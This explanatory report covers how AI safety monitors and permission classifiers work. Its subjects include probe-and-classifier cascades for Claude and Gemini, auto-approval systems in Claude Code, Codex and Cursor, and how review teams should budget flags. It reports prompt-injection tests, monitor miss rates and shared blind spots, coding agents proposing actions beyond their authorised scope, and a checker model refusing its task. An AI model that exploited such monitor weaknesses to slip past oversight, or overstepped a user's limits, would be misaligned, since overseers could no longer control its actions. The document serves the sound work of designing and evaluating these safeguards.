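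*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's first system. The new system uses a linear probe as its low-compute check. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from labelled examples and adds the results to give a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

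An exchange between a user and Claude passes through the system as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while Claude writes. It uses a running average, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it.
2. If the score passes a cut-off, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the response together.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.
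4. If the combined score passes a final cut-off, the system blocks the rest of the response.

Each of the probe's training examples had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful response can have a harmless beginning. A standard training method would push the probe towards rating such beginnings as harmful, a difficulty that affects any monitor judging unfinished work. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then rate a harmless opening as harmless, while a confident false alarm carried a heavy penalty.

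Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which is similar to the report-only modes in network security. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system marked 50 (0.05%) for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared 99% of the exchanges it checked, and refusing everything the probe flagged would have meant 110 times as many refusals. The probe can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags because a mistaken flag only leads to a second check. Anthropic compares this escalation to passing a request to a manager.

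The table compares four versions of the system. The last column counts serious bypasses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost (first row = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
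| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. When the first stage was a small classifier, it passed only about 10% of traffic to the second stage but still used 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything. Replacing that classifier with a probe eliminated most of the first stage's compute.

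The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. The rebuilt version of the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The evidence on bypasses is also limited. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts on the newest system and would have found about four at the older design's rate, so luck could explain part of the difference.

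A cascade also misses any harmful exchange that its first stage passes, because the second stage never checks it. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade has a recall of 85.5%. The first cut-off should therefore be low. In the version with a small classifier first, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage marked the vast majority of known attacks.

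### When the first check is sure

Anthropic's system can clear an exchange with the probe alone, but it needs the second classifier to judge one harmful. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two cut-offs instead. A prompt to Gemini passes if it scores below the lower cut-off, and the system treats it as an attack if it scores above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a larger model for a decision.

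Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts led to fewer weighted errors than using either alone. A cascade of the two could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Past a certain point, consulting Flash more often made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the cases where it had high confidence. But the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

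The table shows error rates for four classifiers working alone. The "selected probe" is the design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
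| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely affects the result when the prompt is very long. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Across all the tests, including some the table leaves out, Flash still had a slightly lower weighted error rate than the selected probe, 2.04% against 2.64%.

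Every classifier in the table flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. A company with many security professionals among its users should therefore expect a much higher false positive rate than one whose users mostly write ordinary software, and an overall average would not show this difference.

### Whether the response continues during the second check

A mark from the first stage is a form of allow and flag if the response keeps reaching the user while the second classifier works. Otherwise, it is a brief hold. Cunningham and colleagues say that a final flag blocks all later text, but they don't say whether Claude's output pauses during the second check. Anthropic writes elsewhere that its classifiers watch for harm "while the main conversation flows naturally". That suggests the output continues, but the description is too general to settle how the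 cascade works.

If the output continues during the second check, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the system cuts it off. The cutoff then prevents only the harm that the unwritten part would have done. That could be most of the harm if the dangerous details come late, or very little if they come in the first paragraph. A slow second check makes this worse because more of the answer can reach the user before the cutoff.

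Other systems avoid the problem by making the user wait. Bifrost, a gateway between a company's software and the AI models it uses, can run Microsoft's content checks on a model's output. It holds the response until all of it has been collected and checked, so a user who would normally see text appear word by word waits until the end. Checking only the prompt, as Kramár and colleagues did, can be quicker because the check can finish before the model writes anything, but it can't detect harm that first appears in the response.

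### Services that return only a label

Some services score content and let the customer decide how to act on the score. With OpenAI's moderation interface, for example, a customer's software can block a message, send it to a moderator or ignore the score.

Microsoft's content filter for AI models on its Azure cloud rates hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and by default blocks anything rated medium or above. Customers can move the cut-off up or down a level. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* lists a setting called "Annotate only", in which the filter blocks nothing and returns its ratings with the response. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use this setting or to turn filtering off entirely, and in May 2026 Microsoft Learn still advised them to apply for that approval.

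Requiring approval makes sense because Microsoft can't tell whether a customer will review the ratings or only log them. Microsoft also monitors its Azure OpenAI service for abuse, separately from the filter, so the customer's review may not be the only one.

Anthropic gives developers less freedom with Fable 5. In its apps, a triggered classifier sends the request to a Claude Opus model, and the user is notified of the switch. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a block by default, along with the category of the reason. They can then retry with another model or set up an automatic fallback. The category helps them decide what to do next, but they can't override the block and have Fable 5 answer.

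### Disagreement over what counts as risky

Measuring a classifier's calibration and error rates requires knowing which cases were harmful. In cybersecurity, this often depends on facts outside the text. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The high-risk category includes penetration testing, where professionals break into a system to test its defences. According to Anthropic, the difference between this and a crime is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier that sees only the request may be unable to determine.

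The line can also move when the company changes its policy. Fable 5.1, a later version, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 restricted. Blocking the same request could therefore be correct under the old policy but a false positive under the new one.

Even with the same information, reviewers can disagree. Turan's three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance, labelled each action as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Reviewers who choose labels at random will sometimes agree, so Turan used a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

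κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of pairs of reviewers who agree, averaged over all the actions. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the reviewers use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Turan's reviewers scored 0.52, about halfway between the two. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs of reviewers agreed 71% of the time.

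Much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Turan measured agreement between pairs of reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which was 0.71 for the cautious and compliance reviewers but 0.42 for the cautious and pragmatic ones. A more accurate detector wouldn't resolve this, because reviewers could agree about what an action might do and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

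The majority view of the three reviewers matched Turan's labels on 74% of the actions. A monitor that reproduced the majority view perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on about a quarter of them, which limits what a test score based on those labels can mean.

The figure of 0.52 is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan instructed the simulated reviewers to have different attitudes to risk, which builds in some disagreement. But one language model played all three roles, so the reviewers may share the same gaps in knowledge, which would make them agree too much. Turan also chose many of the actions because they were ambiguous or deceptive, so reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary work.

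Even then, kappa might not rise. If two reviewers each call 98% of actions safe, they will agree about 96% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 98% gives a kappa of only about 0.5. An organisation that measures agreement among its own reviewers should report the percentage agreement as well as kappa. It should also decide whose attitude to risk the labels are meant to reflect before using them to set a cut-off.

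### Shared blind spots

Trusted monitoring uses scores in the same general way, sending the most suspicious actions to a more careful check. The monitor may fail to recognise the same harmful actions as the agent it watches, especially if the two learned from similar data. Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, 1% will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% will when they miss the same actions.

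Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that different kinds of monitor make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, the rankings from the probe and a separate classifier differed more than the rankings from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

But the probe in that experiment read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and its training labels came from a classifier based on the same model. The separate classifiers were also versions of Anthropic's models, trained on largely the same examples, so a mistake in those examples could affect all of them. Google DeepMind's cascade has a similar overlap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash can serve as the second check on prompts addressed to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing such monitors on known attacks won't reveal a type of harm that nobody thought to include.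 To find one, an independent reviewer has to examine a sample of the cases that every monitor passed.

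## What coding agents do with a doubtful action

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before each shell command or file change, until Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and later made it the default. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gained similar systems that spring. In all three products, a second model now approves or blocks most doubtful actions. Claude Code does allow and flag suspicious material that its agent reads, but the flag goes to the agent itself.

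### A tool call in auto mode

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of Claude Code's documentation, gives a fixed order for handling each tool call. With some exceptions, it works like this:

1. Claude Code checks the written rules of the user and the organisation. A rule can allow the action, deny it or require a prompt. Very broad rules, such as one that allows any shell command, stop applying while auto mode is on.
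2. If no rule settles the matter, actions that only read and edits to files in the user's working folder go ahead.
3. Nearly everything else waits while a classifier decides whether it may run.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and can try another route. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recent blocks.
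5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the action turns auto mode on again.

In step 3, the action is held briefly while a model reviews it, and the user takes over only at step 5. An unattended run has no user to ask. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit, but now the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

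The classifier follows rules written in ordinary prose. Some are absolute, such as the rule against sending private data to outsiders. Others don't apply if the user has asked for the specific action. Anthropic's example is a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. The user authorises one by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

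To judge consent, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they might contain hostile text. The classifier still fails most often at judging consent. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

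### Codex and Cursor

Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it needs approval only to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a system in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews the requests for approval.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewing agent instead, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

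Cursor combines a list of approved calls, a sandbox and a classifier, as Cursor's *Run Modes* explains. The table compares the three products.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without the second model | Actions the rules allow, most reads, and most edits in the working folder | Actions permitted inside the sandbox | Calls on the approved list, and shell commands that can run in the sandbox |
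| What the second model can read | User messages and tool calls | Messages, tool calls and tool results; it can also make read-only checks | The action in context; it can also open files in the project |
| What the agent gets after a block | The reason | The reason, and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user | An explanation |
| When the user is asked, or the work stops | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, or when the agent chooses to ask | When the agent still thinks the action makes sense |

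Cursor handles disputed blocks the most selectively. It prompts the user when the agent and the classifier disagree, which is a reasonable sign that the action is doubtful, but it relies on the agent to decide which blocks are worth disputing. Claude Code and Codex count blocks instead, so they can detect an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but they may never ask the user about a single mistaken block.

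*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Codex's reviewer denies about 1%. These figures don't show which product is stricter, because each sends different actions for review. Gomes and McPeak don't publish a miss rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent had overstepped.

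While testing Cursor's classifier, Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly and looked for verdicts that changed, for example six approvals and four blocks. They treated this as a sign of a vague policy or prompt and tightened the classifier until it was more consistent. In live use, an action with such a split would also be a good candidate for a flag, but a single run returns only "allow" or "block", so the split wouldn't be visible.

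### Warnings addressed to the agent

A prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or other source to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In auto mode, a probe scans each tool result before the agent sees it. If the probe finds something suspicious, the agent still receives the result, along with a warning to distrust the content and keep to what the user asked for.

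Claude Code treats reports from subagents, to which the main agent delegates parts of a task, in a similar way. The classifier can block a dangerous-looking task before a subagent starts it, and it reviews what the subagent did once it finishes. According to Claude Code's documentation, if the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report comes with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

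Allowing and flagging suits these cases. Reading a hostile page usually does no damage by itself, and the classifier can still block a harmful action that follows, so most of the harm is still preventable when the flag arrives. Withholding the page could deprive the agent of information it needs, and some suspicious pages, such as an article about prompt injection, are harmless. The review rate is also close to 100%, because the warning arrives with the content.

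The weakness is that the reviewer is the same agent the planted text is meant to mislead. If the agent follows the text despite the warning, the only remaining check is on its later actions. Sending the flag to the user as well would add a reviewer the text hasn't already influenced, though the user might ignore the extra notices.

The published tests don't show how much the warnings help. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on each of three Claude models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with its protections off, or about two in 2,160. That difference is too small to be much evidence that the warnings work, and auto mode's classifier was running too.

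Codex had more room to improve. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published these results. Commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation before accepting that auto mode has solved prompt injection.

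### Error rates and unstated limits

In Anthropic's original test, the classifier had a 0.4% false positive rate and a 17% miss rate. The test also included 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, of which the classifier missed 5.7%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so these rates may be out of date.

Later tests gave very different results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and found a miss rate of 81.0%, or 70.3% for the actions that the classifier evaluated. They caution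 that neither number is comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on operations tasks that did not always state exactly what the agent was allowed to change. The products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% respectively of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the limit appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results, so the checkers had no access to it.

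Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
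| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the original rates because the checkers don't always give the same verdict twice. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which moving a cut-off can't do. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Real users would probably state their limits less completely than Yang and colleagues, who took the limits from the answer key.

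Using a stronger model for the check helped much less. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

These results suggest that much of the doubt about an agent's action is doubt about what the user wants. The user can settle that doubt in a sentence, often when a better classifier could not. This is a good argument for asking the user, though it doesn't establish whether to ask before the task, before the action or afterwards.

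### How well people review prompts

Anthropic tested the older method, where the user approves each command, on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

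The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937.

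Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't say how it separated the two effects. The next section looks at how fatigue limits a reviewing team.

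Anthropic sells auto mode and designed the comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers were also working on projects that weren't theirs, and might have been more careful with their own files. But even if people were four times as likely to refuse dangerous commands in their own projects, they would stop only 54%, still far fewer than auto mode did. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

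A more serious limitation for doubtful actions is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier needed only to recognise the danger and the tester needed only to read the prompt. The study couldn't measure the advantage a user has when an action is harmful only because the user meant something else.

Real-world use is consistent with the study. Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. That rate alone is weak evidence, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that users do object when asked about the direction of the work.

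Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had similarly permissive rules. A policy of holding nearly every action can therefore let many through without a flag.

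### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared the two methods on real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

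Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison uses real projects, which the tester study lacked, but nobody assigned the sessions to the two modes at random. People may switch to manual approval when their work is risky. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If that is common, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked as well as auto mode.

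Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they could also differ when both modes are equally safe. Suppose serious harm is equally common in both modes and the safety systems flag every case of it, but they flag auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often overall. The extra harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage, producing the same 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the share of all sessions flagged in each mode and grading a random sample of unflagged ones.

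### Holding fewer actions, and flagging some

There is strong evidence against asking a busy user to approve every command. In the customer records example, where the reviewer recognises 80% of bad edits, holding an edit is better than allowing it without a flag once the risk passes 0.875%. If the reviewer recognises only 13.6% of bad edits, that threshold rises to about 5.1%. A click costs much less than the $70 the example assumes for a review and a delay, so the threshold for a permission prompt is lower, but poor attention still raises it about sixfold.

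None of this counts against holding actions in general. Auto mode holds actions for a classifier to check, and it performed far better than the testers. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who read every command carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. For everyone else, a few questions about the plan and its limits would probably do more good than dozens about individual commands.

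None of these tests compared flagging with blocking. One way to try flagging would be to flag every action that auto mode's quick first stage marks as suspect but its slower second stage clears. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, then at the error rates Anthropic published in March, this would add about 8,100 flags per 100,000 actions and catch about ten harmful actions that now get through. About one flag in 780 would mark a real problem, but in the customer records example, a review is worthwhile only if at least one in 360 does.

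It looks more promising for Claude Code to flag a narrower group of actions, those approved because the classifier inferred the user's consent, since it often detects the danger and then wrongly makes that inference. The user would be the natural reviewer and could answer a simple question at the end of the task, such as whether they meant the agent to delete those three branches. Anthropic hasn't published how many actions fall into this group, and the method would suit only actions that the user could still reverse by then.

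How carefully users would answer is also unknown. They would see fewer questions than with permission prompts, at a better moment and with the result in front of them. But no work would be held up until they replied, so they might close the list unread. A company could test this by randomly assigning recoverable actions of this kind to be blocked, held for the user, or allowed and flagged, then measuring the unrepaired harm and lost working time under each.

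## How many flags a reviewing team can afford

A team's escalation budget is the number of flagged cases it has time to examine in a given period. When a monitor raises more flags than that, some go unread, and the team can find less harm than it would with a monitor that flagged fewer cases.

### Why a looser cut-off can find less harm

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can examine 2,000. The table compares two cut-offs for the same monitor.

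| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Flags a day | about 2,060 | about 10,080 |
| Share of flags reviewed | 97% | 20% |
| Harmful actions reviewed, random order | 58 | 16 |
| Harmful actions reviewed, highest scores first | about 60 | about 60 |

The loose cut-off flags 20 more harmful actions and 8,000 more harmless ones. If reviewers pick flags at random, they see 16 harmful actions a day instead of 58, even though the monitor's recall is higher. Reviewing flags in order of arrival is no better, because unread flags pile up at about 8,080 a day. After ten days, a new flag waits behind 40 days of work.

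Ranking the queue by score prevents most of the damage from a loose cut-off, because reviewers who start with the highest scores read nearly the same 2,000 cases under either cut-off. The loose cut-off still doesn't help them catch more harmful actions, because the other 20 are among 8,000 flags that nobody reads.

Hiring more reviewers may not be worthwhile either. About one in 400 of the extra flagged actions is harmful, and at the costs in the customer records example, a review pays for itself only if the rate is above one in 360. If the typical harm were $100,000 instead of $10,000, the break-even rate would be one in 3,600, and hiring would be worthwhile.

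A better ranking can save a lot of reviewing even when it barely changes overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

### Choosing what to flag

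The simplest rule is to flag as many of the highest-scoring cases as the team can read. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested a version of this rule on requests to websites, where a fast model passes suspicious requests to a slower, more careful check. They set each model's cut-off to escalate 5%, 1% or 0.1% of harmless requests. The 2,000 reviews in the example above correspond to about 0.2%, near the bottom of that range.

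Models that look equally good with a large budget can differ with a small one. With a 5% budget, the commercial models Jev and Clef escalated 99% and 98% of path traversal attacks, in which a request tries to reach files that the website doesn't mean to publish. With a 0.1% budget, Clef escalated 68% of these attacks, while Jev still escalated at least 82% of every type of attack tested. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained on other types of attack, fell from 81% to 6%. A team should therefore compare monitors at the number of flags it can review.

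A single source of odd but harmless activity can also use up a shared review budget. Kisielewicz and colleagues looked at 21 sites with enough harmless traffic to compare. Jev escalated none of the requests from 11 sites but 88% of those from another, whose software kept sending a stray pair of brackets. Correcting the monitor for that site would take much less work than reviewing its requests.

The Neyman-Pearson criterion, a related rule from statistics, fixes the false positive rate and maximises recall. The best method is to rank cases by how many times more common their features are among harmful actions than among harmless ones, then flag from the top until the false positive rate reaches its limit. When harm is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so this is almost the same as flagging a fixed share. The results differ when harmful actions surge. If 5,000 of the million actions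 were harmful, the Neyman-Pearson rule, with its strict cut-off, would raise about 5,000 flags, while a fixed share would still raise 2,000 and miss many real problems.

An overseer can also set the miss rate and accept the false alarms that result, but there can be a great many of them. When Turan required a monitor to miss none of the dangerous actions in a deliberately difficult set, the monitor had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried a rule designed to dismiss no more than 5% of attacks of known types. It escalated or raised an alert on 0.9% of harmless traffic with Jev, but on 32.6% with Clef-flash, a smaller version of Clef. A team with a fixed number of reviewers can't promise a miss rate until it has worked out how many flags that rate would produce.

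Any limit on flags also implies a judgment about how many false alarms are worth reviewing to catch one more harmful action. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) studied bank account applications, where the usual target was the highest recall at a 5% false positive rate. They calculated that this target amounts to treating one missed fraud as about as bad as 18 false alarms. In the example of the company's agents, a team that stops at the strict cut-off is deciding that finding one more harmful action isn't worth 400 reviews. The company should check whether it agrees with that judgment.

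### Ranking by the harm a review can prevent

A score usually measures how likely harm is, but reviewers should also consider how much harm they could prevent and how long the review would take. In the terms of the cost model, the value of a minute of review is

p × H × d × s / minutes needed,

where p is the chance of harm, H its size, d the chance that the reviewer recognises it and s the share they can still recover. The table gives four invented flags, with d at 80%.

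| Flagged action | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Recoverable share | Minutes | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to a test database | 30% | $1,000 | 90% | 5 | $43 |
| Payment that the bank can't recall | 5% | $50,000 | 0% | 10 | $0 |
| Bulk edit of customer records | 3% | $50,000 | 90% | 10 | $108 |
| Change to one access permission | 2% | $10,000 | 90% | 1 | $144 |

Reviewers should check the permission change first, even though it is the least likely to cause harm, because they can check it in a minute and reverse most of any damage. They should check the payment last unless reviewing it would reveal something useful about the agent or user behind it.

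The harm that a review can prevent changes while a flag waits. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, studied this problem for social media posts. A post that breaks the rules does harm each time someone views it, so a reviewer can prevent only the harm from future views. Platforms rank posts by the probability that they break the rules, either alone or multiplied by recent views or expected future views.

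Even the last of these can waste reviews when nobody yet knows which posts will spread. In Gocmen and colleagues' example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers have time for one post. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, after which half of the videos do no more harm and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Reviewers who rank posts by current or expected harm check every new video, so each text does its full 10 units. If they wait one period to see which videos spread, total harm falls from 10 units per period to 8, with 3 from the new video and an average of 5 from unreviewed texts.

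Gocmen and colleagues propose a ranking that caps a post's predicted future views, so that a small chance of enormous reach counts for less. In simulations it prevented as many harmful views as the existing methods with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The view counts came from real YouTube videos, but the researchers made up the probability that each video broke the rules. An agent's change to software could similarly wait for the next automated test if it would do little damage in the meantime.

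### Random checks of unflagged actions

To estimate recall, a team also has to use some of its review time to check actions the monitor passed. When harm is rare, a simple random sample of these contains few harmful actions. The strict cut-off leaves 40 harmful actions among about 998,000 unflagged ones, or one in 25,000. A team that checks 200 of them a day would find one about every four months.

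Checks that find no harm still give the team a rough upper limit on how many harmful actions the monitor misses. If a month of checks covers 6,000 unflagged actions and finds no harm, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged action in 2,000 is harmful. That still allows for up to 500 missed harmful actions a day, which would make the monitor's recall 11% instead of 60%.

The team learns more from its checks if it concentrates them on cases where the monitor is likely to be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling such groups more heavily, then weighting the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose the team splits its 200 daily checks evenly between two groups. The first is the 8,000 actions just below the strict cut-off, 20 of which are harmful. The second is the remaining 990,000, which contain another 20 harmful actions. In a month,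 the team would find seven or eight harmful actions in the first group, each representing about 2.7 missed actions a day. It would probably find none in the second, where each one found would represent about 330 a day. The estimate would be fairly good near the cut-off and very poor everywhere else.

These 200 checks leave 1,800 reviews for flags. If the team drops flags at random, it will see about six fewer harmful actions a day. It will miss fewer of them if it drops the lowest-scoring flags instead.

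Checks can also improve the monitor. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, modelled a platform that learns whether a post was harmful only if a person reviews it. If the platform sends reviewers only the posts that most need a decision now, it ignores how reviewing other posts could improve its later decisions. They added a separate queue for posts whose labels would be especially useful and gave it priority, but limited it to one post at a time so that training wouldn't take up all of the reviewers' time.

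### How long a flag waits

Reviewers who can handle 100 flags a day will sometimes fall behind even if only 95 arrive, because flags come in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, flags arrive at random, review times vary at random and one reviewer works around the clock, taking flags in order. The average time in days between a flag and its completed review is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

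The table applies this formula to a team that can review 100 flags a day. To show the effect of waiting, it also assumes that 90% of the harm is recoverable at first and that this share halves every 12 hours. The average recoverable share is then 90% × spare capacity / (spare capacity + 1.39).

| Flags arriving per day | Average time to completed review | Average number of flags open | Harm still recoverable at review | Total recoverable harm (80 flags = 100) |
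|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 | 84% | 100 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 9 | 79% | 106 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 | 70% | 99 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 | 38% | 55 |

Going from 80 to 99 flags a day makes the average wait 20 times as long and cuts the harm that reviewers can recover by almost half. Under these assumptions, the team does best with about 90 flags a day. The last column assumes that all flagged actions are equally likely to be harmful, but the extra actions flagged by a looser cut-off are usually less likely to be, so the best number is probably lower. A team that keeps every reviewer busy all day is therefore likely to recover less harm.

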